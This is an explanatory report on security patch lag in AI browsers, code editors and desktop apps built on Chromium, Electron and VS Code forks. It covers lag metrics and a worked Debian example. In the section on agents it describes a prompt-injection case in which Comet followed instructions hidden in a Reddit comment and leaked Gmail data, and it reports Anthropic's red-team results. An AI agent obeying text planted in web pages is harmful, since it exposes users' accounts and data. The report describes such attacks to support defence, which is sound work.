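# Patch lag and dependency risk in AI products built on forked software

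## What a forked product inherits, and how a security fix reaches its users

Most of the code in many AI browsers, AI code editors and AI desktop apps comes from open-source projects that other people maintain. The three most important projects are Chromium, the browser code from which Google makes Chrome; Electron, a framework that packs Chromium into a desktop application; and Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Starting from one of these saves a company years of work. *Lost in Translation*, by Paloscia, Solomos and colleagues, puts Chromium at over 33 million lines of code, far more than a young company could write or even read. But the company also inherits the code's flaws, including those nobody has found yet. Each time the original project fixes one, the company has to fetch the fix and deliver it to its own users.

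A *fork* is a copy of a project's source code that a company changes and maintains separately. The original project is the fork's *upstream*, and the products that take code from it are *downstream*. To deliver an upstream security fix to their customers, the fork's developers have to merge the new upstream code with their own changes, test the result and ship an update. Until they do, an attacker can use the flaw against those customers, even if Chrome's users have been safe for weeks.

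### The two chains of dependence

An AI browser is built directly on Chromium, which supplies the *engine* (the code that loads web pages and runs their scripts), basic security and support for extensions. The browser's maker adds its own interface and an AI agent. Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?* describes this arrangement in all three products its reviewer tried, including Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity.

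Dia, from The Browser Company, has the same structure. In *Keeping Dia Secure*, the company promises to follow new Chromium releases and urgent fixes "on an aggressive cadence". It also lists the Chromium features it has turned off, such as Google account sync and sending usage statistics to Google.

OpenAI's Atlas was also a Chromium browser, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas, which was to stop working on August 9, 2026, and moved the agent's browsing, including account logins, into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*).

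AI code editors depend on a longer chain of software. Electron combines Chromium with Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, so that developers can build desktop software with web technology. VS Code is built on Electron, and the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf are forks of VS Code. A Chromium fix therefore normally passes through Electron and then VS Code before it reaches either editor. OX Security, a company that sells security software, reported in *The Curse of the Fork* in 2025 that both editors had fallen well behind.

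Cursor (2026) announced on August 14 that SpaceX had acquired it. Ehsan (2026) reported its new name, Grok Build, on December 1 in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. Nearly all the published security evidence still uses the name Cursor.

AI desktop apps are built directly on Electron rather than on VS Code. Anthropic's Claude app is one example, and Gruber (2026) attributes that choice partly to engineers on the team who had previously worked on Electron itself. Electron's maintainers list ChatGPT as another, so OpenAI still depends on Chromium after its retreat from Atlas.

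Every Electron application carries its own copy of the engine. Someone who has Chrome, Slack and Claude installed has three copies of Chromium, and updating Chrome does not update the other two. Electron's maintainers argue that bundling the engine lets a developer send out a security fix without waiting for customers to upgrade their operating systems, and that operating system makers have not reliably updated their built-in web components with the same urgency. The argument is reasonable, but users benefit only if the developer does send out the fix.

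User numbers are rough. Contrary Research, which writes about companies for investors, gives Cursor more than one million daily users as of December 2025. OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* puts Cursor and Windsurf together at 1.8 million users, without citing a source. The maintainers of Electron, the underlying framework, estimate that most of the world's desktop computers run at least one Electron application. They have an interest in a large figure, but the estimate seems plausible because their list of applications includes Slack, Discord, Notion and Docker.

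### One fix, from discovery to restart

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the handling of a Chrome security flaw into five steps: someone finds it, the team triages it, a developer fixes it, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser. A downstream product adds steps between the release and the restart.

Finding a flaw can take years. In early 2026, Google's own AI tools found one that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Once a flaw is reported, the security team triages it by checking that it is real, reproducing it, rating its severity and assigning it to an engineer. At this stage, according to Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, only the security team and the engineers directly involved can see reports of flaws rated medium or worse.

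The *patch gap* begins when a developer adds a fix to Chromium's public source code. In *The Chromium Chronicle #32*, Ressler (2023) defines it as ending when the fix ships in a stable Chrome update, while Google's 2026 account extends it until the fix reaches users' machines. The longer definition is more useful for a downstream product because a fix protects nobody until it is running. In this report, the patch gap is therefore the time from when a fix becomes visible in public source code to when it is running on users' machines.

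Chrome itself used to take longer to release security fixes. TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches* quotes Google's figures for late 2019, when the median wait for a release fell from 33 days in Chrome 76 to 15 days in Chrome 78. Google now puts the total time for triage, repair, testing and release at one to two days. To work this quickly, the team copies fixes straight into the current release, depending on their severity, because fixes that go through ordinary development typically take weeks to reach the stable version. Google is also moving Chrome to a new major version every two weeks.

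When Google releases the update, it also discloses the flaws that the update fixes. Each flaw gets a *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that lets browser makers, customers and government agencies confirm that they mean the same flaw. *Accepted chromium 150.0.7871.46-1~deb13u1 (source) into proposed-updates* (2026), the July notice in which the Linux distribution Debian accepted Chromium 150, contains a typical list of these flaws. One entry is CVE-2026-13775, a "use after free" in the graphics code, which means that the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it.

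The upstream release of a fix also starts the *patch lag*, the part of the patch gap that a downstream product adds. The lag ends when the product's maker ships an update that contains the fix. Intego, a security company, recorded an example in April 2023, when attackers were already using a flaw in Chromium. Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Vivaldi had the fix on April 14. Brave shipped it the next day and Opera on April 18, for patch lags of one day and four days.

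For an AI browser, the lag is the time one company takes to merge upstream fixes. The amount of work varies because a single merge can include many fixes. PiunikaWeb (2026) counted 429 fixed vulnerabilities in the update that moved Dia to Chromium 149 in June.

For a code editor forked from VS Code, the delays at each stage add up. According to its release policy, Electron releases a new major version with every second major version of Chromium, ideally on the same day. Electron (2026) announced version 42, with Chromium 148, on May 7. Between major versions, the maintainers issue smaller updates, and they supply security fixes to the three latest release lines. VS Code's developers then have to adopt the new Electron, and the editor's maker has to merge the new VS Code. If Electron needs two days for a fix, VS Code another week and the editor's maker three more weeks, the editor's patch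 lag is 30 days.

Most programs download an update in the background and apply it when the user next restarts them. The patch gap stays open for that user until the restart, and people put off restarting. Google calls this wait a significant contributor to the risk, given how quickly it now prepares its fixes.

### Why a published fix helps attackers too

Anyone can watch Chromium's public repository, compare the code before and after a security fix, and work out what the flaw was. Ressler, writing for Chrome's developers, names "bad actors and exploit brokers" among the people who do this, and tells her colleagues not to bother disguising security fixes, because skilled attackers will see through it. She also rejects the excuse that an old flaw can wait a little longer. Once the fix is public, the flaw is easier to attack, however long it went unnoticed.

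Security people call such a flaw an *n-day*, meaning that it is already public or fixed upstream but still present in products that have not updated. The *n* is the number of days since the flaw became known. A *zero-day* is a flaw that attackers use before any fix exists. In March 2026, The Hacker News reported two zero-days in Chrome that Google had discovered on March 10 and knew had exploits. A browser maker can do little about a zero-day except write a fix quickly, but the fix for an n-day is already available, so the product's exposure depends on how fast its maker merges and ships it.

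A flaw may begin as a zero-day known to one group of attackers and become an n-day that many more can exploit once Chromium's developers publish the fix. According to The Record's *Another Chrome and Edge exploit published online*, two n-day exploits appeared in public in one week of 2021. Both targeted flaws in V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, that its developers had already fixed in the source code.

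Chromium's developers keep the detailed report of a security flaw closed after they fix it, partly to protect people who use other products with the same code, and open it within about 14 weeks, according to the project's security FAQ. Companies that build on Chromium can ask for earlier access. If a fork runs more than 14 weeks behind, attackers can read both the original bug report and the fix for flaws the fork still contains.

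A successful attack on the engine does not usually give the attacker control of the whole computer, because Chromium runs a web page's code inside a *sandbox*, which keeps it away from the rest of the machine. One of the exploits published in 2021 could run an attacker's code but could not get out of the sandbox, The Record noted, so a criminal would have needed a second flaw, called a sandbox escape. Google paid $250,000 to the person who reported one such flaw, CVE-2025-4609, according to OX Security.

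In an Electron application, the barriers depend more on the developer. Electron's *Security* guide warns that Electron "is not a web browser" and that the application's own code can reach the user's files and the command line. The maintainers advise developers to turn on the sandbox for every part of the program that displays web content. Where a browser would ask the user for a permission, such as the use of the microphone, Paloscia and colleagues report that an Electron application grants every request unless its developer has arranged otherwise.

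A list of upstream CVEs does not cover every security flaw in a fork. Chromium's developers label a bug as a security flaw only if it affects Chrome as Google builds it. A company that compiles the code with other settings may turn a harmless bug into a dangerous one, and according to the FAQ, that company is responsible for finding out. Forks also have flaws of their own. The Browser Company's *Our latest updates on Security* (2025) disclosed that earlier versions of Dia for the Mac let a website fill the whole screen without the usual notice, so a malicious site could draw a fake address bar. The company rated the flaw high severity.

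### What an agent adds to the risk

Most attacks on a browser engine need the victim to open a page that the attacker controls. In an ordinary browser, a person picks the pages and may notice an odd address or a suspicious link, but an AI agent picks pages by itself. When the Consumer Reports reviewer asked Atlas to compare two laptops, it searched the web and checked the specifications against sites he had never mentioned. This is useful, but it also means the engine loads more unfamiliar pages without anyone looking at each one first.

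The agent also has access to data that attackers would want to steal. In the same review, Atlas read the messages in a Gmail account after the reviewer had logged in, and Comet asked for a standing connection to the account. United Nations University's *Perplexity Comet* points out that, at work, Comet can also read and act on a company's internal portals and online business software.

Prompt injection may make an unpatched browser engine more dangerous. An attacker hides instructions in the text of a page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, put such text in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent went to the user's Gmail and gave away information from it. This attack doesn't rely on a flaw in Chromium, so updating Chromium won't prevent it. But an attacker who can send an agent to Gmail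 this way can presumably also send it to a page that exploits an unpatched engine.

The risk is even greater in code editors, because their agents work where the source code and passwords are. Contrary Research describes Cursor as an editor with agents that change many files at once and with direct access to the terminal, the window where a developer types commands. A sandbox is meant to keep web content away from capabilities like these.

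A flaw in Cursor's cloud service illustrates what an attacker could reach through a browsing agent's session. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613*, a hostile web page could run code in the session until Cursor fixed the flaw on March 31, 2026. That code could then reach the session's files, source code, credentials, and access tokens for GitHub, where many companies keep their software. The flaw was in Cursor's own service, not in inherited software, but an attacker who broke into such a session through an old Chromium flaw could reach the same things.

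## Choosing between a fork, a framework, an extension and a remote browser

A company that wants its AI product to open web pages can fork Chromium, use Electron, fork VS Code, write an extension for a browser that people already have, use the operating system's web component, or run browsers on its own servers. The choice determines who must deliver each engine fix to users for as long as the product exists.

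| Way to build | Who ships engine fixes | What the maker gains | What the maker loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork Chromium (Comet, Dia) | The product's maker, after merging them from Chromium | Control of the whole browser, including how an agent operates it | Engineering time for merges; some Google services; users who won't switch browsers |
| Build on Electron (the ChatGPT and Claude desktop apps) | The product's maker, after Electron's maintainers release them | Access to local files; mostly the same code on Windows, macOS and Linux | A small download; protections that a browser would supply ready-made |
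| Fork VS Code (Cursor, Windsurf) | The editor's maker, normally after Electron and VS Code | A finished editor, every part of which the maker can change | The shortest route for fixes; Microsoft's extension store |
| Write a browser extension (Claude in Chrome) | The browser's maker | The user's existing logins and tabs; no engine to maintain | Control of the browser; independence from its maker; direct access to local files |
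| Use the operating system's web component | Usually Microsoft or Apple | A small download; no engine to maintain | Control over the engine's version; identical behaviour on every system |
| Run a remote browser (ChatGPT's cloud browser) | The product's maker, on its own servers | Fixes that need no download or restart; tasks that continue in the background | Money for servers; the privacy of browsing on the user's own machine |

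An AI coding assistant can also run as an extension inside Microsoft's own VS Code, an option the table omits. GitHub Copilot does this, and Microsoft ships the engine fixes. The makers of Cursor and Windsurf gave up that arrangement so they could change parts of the editor that an extension cannot.

An app that uses the operating system's web component doesn't contain its own browser engine. On Windows the component is WebView2, which uses Chromium and which Microsoft normally updates automatically. A developer can instead bundle a fixed version of WebView2 with the app, but then has to ship the fixes. On a Mac the component is WKWebView, which uses Apple's WebKit engine, so a developer who supports both systems has to make the app work on two engines with different flaws. Electron's maintainers complain that such components are slow to get updates. That complaint seems weaker for a component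 that updates itself, as WebView2 does, than for one that is updated with the operating system.

The maker of a remote browser still has to install every engine fix, but only on machines it controls, so it doesn't have to persuade users to restart anything. The drawback is reduced privacy. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026) points out that OpenAI can probably see whatever happens inside its cloud browser. A remote session can also hold valuable credentials, as the flaw in Cursor's cloud service showed.

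### The case for forking Chromium

In July 2025, shortly after Perplexity released Comet, Heath asked the company's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, why an agent needs a browser (*Perplexity’s CEO on why the browser is AI’s killer app*, The Verge). Srinivas answered that an agent has to read data from other companies' services and act on them, so it needs to be logged in to them without asking for a password at every step. The user also needs to be able to watch the agent and take over when it fails. A browser on the user's computer already provides all of this. A remote browser would need a server holding the user's logins, and Srinivas expected people to worry about that.

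Srinivas gave several reasons for choosing Chromium. The engine is fast and has a good security design, companies can more easily hire developers for a well-known open-source project, and most people already know Chrome's interface. Comet could also import a user's Chrome data and extensions with one click, which gave the agent access to sites where they were already logged in.

An agent could also use the same services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, without operating their web pages. Srinivas told Heath he expected the protocol to matter within five years, but he thought passing login tokens between its servers was still risky, and he wanted to ship an agent right away.

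According to Business Today's *Why Perplexity is building Comet browser* (2025), Srinivas wanted a browser partly because iOS restricts how apps interact with one another. This is a reason to own a browser but a poor reason to fork Chromium, because Apple has long required iPhone browsers to use WebKit, with exceptions only in recent years and in some regions.

The companies also have commercial reasons to build their own browsers. Engadget's *Perplexity is building a browser in part to collect customer data* reported that Srinivas said on a podcast that Perplexity wanted "to get data even outside the app" to build user profiles, which it might use for advertising. The consultancy Forrester wrote in *Don’t Call It A Browser War* that owning the browser would similarly let OpenAI follow what people did outside ChatGPT, and that a browser that handles logins would bring shopping by AI agents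 much closer.

In *How we built OWL, the new architecture behind our ChatGPT‑based browser, Atlas*, OpenAI engineers Rockot and Goodger (2025) give better technical reasons for a company to control its own browser. Their model works from a single image of the page, but Chromium draws some drop-down menus in separate windows, so they put the menus back into the image. They sent the agent's clicks and keystrokes straight to the web page, bypassing the more privileged part of the browser, so that the agent could not trigger the browser's keyboard shortcuts by accident. They also let the agent work in temporary sessions that started without the user's logins and discarded all cookies at the end. The author of an extension has much less freedom to make such changes, because Google decides what extensions may change in Chrome.

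However, getting people to switch browsers is difficult. When Atlas appeared, Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about OpenAI's new browser* doubted that people had a clear reason to leave Chrome for it. The Browser Company had spent years trying to get people to switch to Arc, the browser it made before Dia, and Arc had barely passed one million App Store downloads. Atlassian still bought the company for $610 million, so a browser can evidently be worth a great deal to its owners without winning many of Chrome's users. But a browser with few users needs the same security fixes as one with many, and its maker has fewer customers to spread the cost across.

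### The extension route

Much of Srinivas's argument concerns access to sites where the user is already logged in, and an extension can provide that too. Anthropic chose an extension, which it began testing on August 26, 2025, with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic launches Claude for Chrome extension research preview with 1,000 users*. The extension is now available on every paid plan. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes an agent that reads pages, clicks links, types, moves between sites and fills in forms, all with the user's existing logins.

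Google ships the engine fixes for Anthropic's Chrome extension, so Anthropic has no Chromium code to merge for it. Users who promptly restart Chrome get each fix as soon as any other Chrome user. However, the extension doesn't work in other Chromium browsers or on phones, and people who want Claude to work with files on their computer still need the desktop app. That app uses Electron, so Anthropic has to ship engine fixes for it anyway.

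An up-to-date engine does not stop prompt injection. Anthropic tested its models with attacks from professional red-teamers. Without extra safeguards, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic then added software that looks for hidden instructions in web content and checks each action before the agent takes it. With both safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was testing its own product, and attackers will keep trying new methods.

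An extension also works inside a browser that may hold many valuable logins. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts such as banking or healthcare, and warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, including anything private that is visible there. Employers can limit the extension to approved sites or turn it off. Using a separate profile gives up some of the convenience that made an extension attractive, but the user still gets browser engine updates promptly.

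An extension therefore looks like the better starting point for a product whose agent only has to read and operate web pages on a desktop computer. A fork makes more sense if the product needs something Chrome does not allow, such as OpenAI's temporary agent sessions, and the company can afford to keep merging fixes for years. Depending on Google is also a business risk, because Google offers its own assistant, Gemini, in Chrome and could change the rules for extensions. That risk may well justify a fork for some companies, but they should treat it as a commercial reason and budget separately for the security work.

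### Atlas, from launch to closure

OpenAI tried the fork first. It released Atlas for the Mac on October 21, 2025, and promised versions for Windows, iOS and Android. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (OpenAI, 2025) argued that ChatGPT could help more from inside a browser because that is where people's "work, tools, and context come together". It also promised frequent new features.

Atlas's engineers considered substantial changes to Chromium to make the browser start faster and handle hundreds of tabs, Rockot and Goodger write, but decided to keep their modifications few so that they could take in new versions quickly. They ran Chromium as a separate process and wrote nearly all of the visible application with Apple's own programming tools, which left much less altered Chromium code to reconcile with each new release. Most of the team worked with a ready-made copy of Chromium and never had to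 compile it, which can take hours. The design sounds sensible, although Rockot and Goodger give no figures for how soon Chromium's fixes reached Atlas users.

OpenAI added features often. Its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes have 18 dated entries for the 20 weeks between October 21, 2025, and March 10, 2026. OpenAI added vertical tabs, tab groups, saved prompts and separate profiles, and fixed many small bugs. None of the entries includes a Chromium version or mentions an engine security fix, and three list only "bug fixes".

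OpenAI may have updated Chromium in any of those releases without mentioning it, so Atlas did not necessarily run an old engine. But a customer could not tell from the notes whether or when a particular Chrome fix had reached Atlas. By comparison, PiunikaWeb reported in June 2026 that Dia had moved to Chromium 149.

A customer also could not learn much by looking up Atlas in a list of known flaws. Appaloosa Scout's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a page from a service that tracks app versions, showed zero known vulnerabilities for a build stamped May 4, 2026. The service warned that this did not guarantee security. It had searched for CVEs listed under Atlas's name, but public databases normally list Chromium's flaws under Chrome.

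Businesses had further reasons for caution. Atlas was still in beta for them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* told them not to use it with confidential or regulated data. OpenAI had not included Atlas in its audits under SOC 2 and ISO, two widely used sets of security standards. Administrators could control some settings, including which extensions employees installed, but they had no separate update channel and could not keep Atlas on a chosen version. A company that forks Chromium starts with a working browser but still has to supply much of what large employers expect, such as security audits and control over updates.

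OpenAI began to change its plans in March 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex* reports that Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, confirmed that the company would combine the three products in one desktop app, partly to reduce fragmentation. The Codex app gained a built-in browser in April, according to Hall's *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser*.

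OpenAI announced the closure of ChatGPT Atlas on July 9, 2026, together with its GPT-5.6 model. Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) lists three replacements OpenAI presented the same day: a fuller browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app, a cloud browser, and a ChatGPT side panel for Chrome. Atlas users had until August 9 to save their bookmarks and other data. Appaloosa Scout's *Version history* includes a build stamped July 24, so OpenAI was still producing builds after the announcement. It never released the promised versions for other systems.

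James Sun of OpenAI explained the decision to discontinue Atlas on X. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), he said the team had found it much harder to get people to change browsers than to build features for the browser they already used. He also said that developing a new browser did not draw on OpenAI's strengths in models and agents. Platformer had pointed to the difficulty of getting people to switch when Atlas launched.

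Sun's reasons, as BGR reported them, do not include the work of keeping Chromium up to date. OpenAI did tell users that "browsers require ongoing security maintenance", but it was explaining why they should stop using a discontinued browser. That maintenance may also have influenced the decision, but this is a guess.

Some news coverage treated the closure as a retreat and linked it to Simo's instruction to staff in March to avoid "side quests". Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) argues instead that OpenAI had split Atlas's functions between the desktop app and the Chrome extension. Engadget's account fits the products better, since OpenAI now offers three ways for its agents to use the web.

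### Who patches the engine after Atlas

Google ships the engine fixes for people who use ChatGPT through the Chrome extension. OpenAI has to update its own servers to patch the cloud browser. For the browser inside the desktop app, OpenAI has much the same duty as it had with Atlas, because the app installs an engine on the user's computer.

TidBITS's *OpenAI Shuffles ChatGPT Apps, Kills Atlas Browser, Improves Voice* reports that the new Mac app uses Electron and takes up 1.45 GB, compared with 159 MB for the old one. TidBITS suspects that code from Atlas accounts for part of the increase. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026) also calls it an Electron app, but says OpenAI may have put another layer on top. Either way, users get engine fixes only when OpenAI ships them.

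The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app has most of the features of a full browser, including multiple tabs, downloads, extensions, saved passwords and website logins on macOS and Windows, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It keeps its cookies and logins separate from Chrome's, which could limit what an attacker gains if the user signs in to only a few sites there, although a serious flaw might let the attacker reach beyond the browser. OpenAI directs people to the Chrome extension when a task needs the accounts they already use in Chrome, so the same request to ChatGPT may run on an engine that Google updates or one that OpenAI updates.

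Atlas remains a risk on any Mac where it is still installed and still opens. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates, so every Chromium flaw found since its last build will stay unfixed in Atlas. Employers who allowed Atlas should remove it from their machines after checking that employees have saved any data they need.

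## Finding a product's engine version and measuring how far behind it is

Release notes often leave out the engine version, as OpenAI's did for Atlas, but a user can usually find it in the product itself. In most Chromium browsers, typing "about:version" into the address bar opens a page with the full Chromium version. The About box is less reliable because it may show only the browser maker's own version number. In editors forked from VS Code, the About box normally lists the VS Code, Electron, Chromium and Node.js versions.

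Many desktop apps don't show their engine version. For *Rise of Inspectron*, Ali, Ghasemisharif and colleagues (2024) found it by running each app's program file as if it were plain Node.js and reading the component versions stored inside. They also read the Chrome version from the running app. A business customer can instead ask the maker for a software bill of materials, which lists the name and version of every piece of outside software in the product. The customer needs a new list for every release because each list describes only one build.

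A website can identify the engine too, but by default Chromium browsers send websites only the major version, which is not enough to show which security fixes a browser has. In the Chromium version 157.0.8103.78, the major version is 157, the second part is nearly always zero, the build is 8103, and the final 78 rises with each update to that build. Google also ships security fixes between major versions, so two browsers that both report "157" may differ by dozens of fixes.

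The next step is to compare the full version number with that of the newest Chrome. Google announces each release on a public blog and lists the number of security fixes. *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced Chrome 157.0.8103.38 on November 3, with 213 fixes. An update takes days or weeks to reach everyone, so some copies of Chrome will be older than the announced version. *Chrome 157 fixes 213 security issues, including 7 critical flaws* (Arntz, 2026) explains how to check a copy of Chrome and install the update by hand.

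A buyer should judge a maker by comparing the newest version it offers with the newest Chrome. The machines in an office may be running older versions, so an administrator needs to know which ones they are running to judge the risk there.

### Four measures of lag

*Major versions behind* is Chrome's current major version minus the product's. It is easy to calculate, but the number of security fixes in a major version varies widely. Chrome 144, released on January 13, 2026, had 10, according to Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 01 13* (2026), a security company's copy of Google's notes. Chrome 150 had 433, according to Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 06 30* (2026). Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) for September lists 230 for Chrome 153. A product one major version behind could therefore be missing ten fixes or several hundred.

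Google has also shortened the time between major versions of Chrome. The version number rose by six in the 24 weeks from January 13 to June 30, or one every four weeks. It rose by seven in the next 18 weeks, as Google moved to a new version every two weeks. A product two versions behind is now about four weeks behind, compared with about eight in the spring.

*Days behind* is the number of days since upstream released the oldest update that the product still lacks. It should not be the age of the product's engine version, because a browser on the newest Chromium is up to date even if that version came out twelve days ago. Counting days rather than versions keeps the measure comparable when upstream changes its release schedule. But a maker who skipped one small update a month ago gets the same score as a maker who has skipped every update since then.

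*Missing fixes* is the number of security fixes that upstream has released and the product lacks. OX Security's count of 94 known flaws in Cursor and Windsurf is an example. The count does not show how long the product has lacked the fixes. A browser that had not merged Chrome 157 by November 4 was missing more than 200 fixes but was only one day late, while a browser that had ignored five fixes for a year would have a count of five.

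*Vulnerability-days* combines the number of missing fixes with the time each has been missing. If a product lacks *n* fixes on day *t*, and upstream released them on days *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, then

V = (*t* − *r*₁) + (*t* − *r*₂) + … + (*t* − *r*ₙ)

Ten fixes that have each been missing for three days add up to 30 vulnerability-days, and so does one fix missing for 30 days. Dividing the total by the number of missing fixes gives the average time they have been available upstream.

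This formula describes a single day, so the choice of day can make a maker look better than it is. Suppose upstream releases 100 fixes every Monday. One maker ships everything on every fourth Monday, and another ships each batch two days late. On the Tuesday after the first maker's release, the first maker has a score of zero and the second has a score of 100. To judge them over a longer period, a buyer should add up how long each fix took to arrive, including fixes already shipped. Over four weeks, the first maker's customers wait 21, 14 and 7 days for the three earlier batches, a total of 4,200 vulnerability-days. The second maker's total is 800.

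Vulnerability-days also depend on how many flaws people find. A 13-day delay in shipping Chrome 144, with its 10 fixes, comes to 130 vulnerability-days, and the same delay in shipping Chrome 157 comes to 2,769. Part of this increase seems to come from the use of AI to find flaws. In its list for Chrome 157, Google credits several flaws to an Anthropic researcher "assisted by Claude" and others to OpenAI's Codex Security. A maker's total can therefore rise steeply in a year even if the maker ships updates as quickly as before. The average wait per fix is a fairer way to compare years.

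Even the average gives every flaw equal weight, whether it lets an attacker run code outside the sandbox or only display a misleading button. All four measures also cover only the patch lag, not the rest of the patch gap.

### A worked example from Debian

Debian packages Chromium for its Linux distribution and, although it doesn't sell an AI browser, publishes everything needed to calculate how far behind its package is. On November 16, 2026, Debian's tracker page for *chromium* listed version 156.0.8078.79. The tracker had flagged a newer upstream version since November 6 and counted 303 open security issues in both Debian's stable release and its development version.

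Debian was one major version behind and was missing 303 fixes. It was 13 days behind, counting from the oldest update it lacked, the first release of Chrome 157 on November 3.

It is tempting to get the vulnerability-days by multiplying 303 flaws by the ten days since the tracker's flag, which gives 3,030. But Google had released Chrome 157 three days before the flag, and it did not ship all 303 fixes at once. Each entry in Debian's list includes the Chrome version that fixed the flaw, and those versions came out on three dates:

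| Chrome version | Released | Fixes missing from Debian | Days missing by November 16 | Vulnerability-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 157.0.8103.38 | November 3 | 212 | 13 | 2,756 |
| 157.0.8103.50 | November 9 | 8 | 7 | 56 |
| 157.0.8103.78 | November 11 | 83 | 5 | 415 |
| Total | | 303 | | 3,227 |

FORSMILE's *【緊急】Google Chrome（Chromium）CVE-2026-125350* (2026), a Japanese security bulletin, lists the dates of the two later versions. The missing fixes had been available for an average of 10.7 days.

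Sources differ slightly on the number of fixes. For the first release, Google counted 213 and Debian lists 212. For the second, Kovacs (2026), in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year*, counted nine and Debian lists eight. These differences are too small to matter here, but anyone who publishes such a count should name the list it came from.

Some of the 303 flaws don't concern Debian's users. The descriptions of 44 of them mention only another operating system: 19 Android, ten macOS, nine Windows and six iOS. Without those, Debian was missing 259 fixes, with 2,773 vulnerability-days. Sorted by the severity that Chromium's developers gave them, the 259 look like this:

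| Severity | Missing fixes | Vulnerability-days |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 72 |
| High | 138 | 1,238 |
| Medium | 65 | 839 |
| Low | 48 | 624 |
| Total | 259 | 2,773 |

The maker of a Mac browser would have to filter the list again, keeping the ten macOS flaws and dropping the 34 that concern only Android, Windows or iOS, which leaves 269. Four of the twelve critical flaws in Debian's full list were in Chrome for Android, so the original filter removes a third of the critical flaws but only about a seventh of the whole list.

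The eight critical flaws account for less than 3% of the vulnerability-days that remain. Attackers were already exploiting another flaw, CVE-2026-125350, but it adds only seven days to the total. According to Kovacs, Google received a report of it on November 6 and fixed it on November 9, and it was the eighth exploited Chrome zero-day of the year. The next day the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its KEV catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited. Chromium's developers rated it high, not critical, so a team that fixed critical flaws first would not have started with it. Vulnerability-days are useful for comparing makers or tracking one maker over time, but they are a poor guide to which fix to ship first.

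Debian would also have looked far better on November 2 than it did on November 16. Its developers uploaded new Chromium packages on October 14, 21 and 28 and on November 2, roughly one a week, and began preparing version 157 on November 4, the day after Google released it. Debian's maintainers have been asking for help with the package since 2022.

The version number was easy to get wrong. The tracker listed Chromium 150 in Debian's stable archive and Chromium 156 in the security archive for the same release. Someone who read only the stable entry would have concluded that Debian was seven major versions behind instead of one.

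### What measurements of real apps have found

The largest survey of Electron apps is a few years old. Ali and colleagues looked through 282 apps in the showcase on Electron's website and managed to download 167. They left out apps that cost money, had been discontinued, or didn't run on Linux or macOS. They checked which Electron release each app's latest version contained.

In May 2023, the newest stable version of Electron was 24. Some apps used releases up to four years old, and most used ones between six months and two years old. Electron released a major version every eight weeks and supported four at a time, so each received fixes for roughly 32 weeks. Most of the apps were therefore probably using versions that had lost support or were about to lose it.

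The survey covered many small and free projects, and it gave an app with a hundred users the same weight as Slack. It also predates most AI desktop apps. It is good evidence that Electron developers in general updated slowly, but weak evidence of how quickly a well-funded AI company updates today. The age of an app's Electron release also doesn't show how many fixes the app was missing.

A more recent list covers five apps, two of them AI products. Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron published the engine versions of these apps on his own computer in *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit* on April 15, 2026, when Chrome was at version 147. The first three columns below use his versions, and the last compares each app with the newest stable Electron.

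| App | Chromium version | Major versions behind Chrome | Major versions behind Electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 146 | 1 | 0 |
| Notion | 144 | 3 | 1 |
| Cursor | 142 | 5 | 2 |
| Discord | 138 | 9 | 4 |
| Slack | 132 | 15 | 7 |

All five Chromium versions are even-numbered because Electron skips the odd ones. Electron did not move to Chromium 148 until May, so in mid-April its newest stable release had Chromium 146. Claude Desktop was one major version behind Chrome, but Anthropic could not have moved it to a newer major version without using an unfinished Electron release.

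The three Electron release lines still receiving fixes in April contained Chromium 146, 144 and 142. Cursor was on the oldest of the three and would lose support at the next major release, about three weeks later, unless its developers upgraded before then. Discord and Slack were on lines that Electron's maintainers no longer supported, so those companies had to find and copy in fixes themselves or go without.

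Cursor's lag can also be measured in days. The first major version it lacked was Chrome 143. Google had scheduled that release for December 2, 2025, according to Winaero's *Google Releases Chrome 142 with Enhanced Security*. That date was 134 days before Pedhapati published his list.

The list comes from one computer on one day, and Pedhapati works for a company with an interest in showing that apps are insecure, but readers can easily check engine versions themselves. An app on his machine might have been waiting for a restart to finish updating, though a gap as large as Slack's is unlikely to come from a single missed restart.

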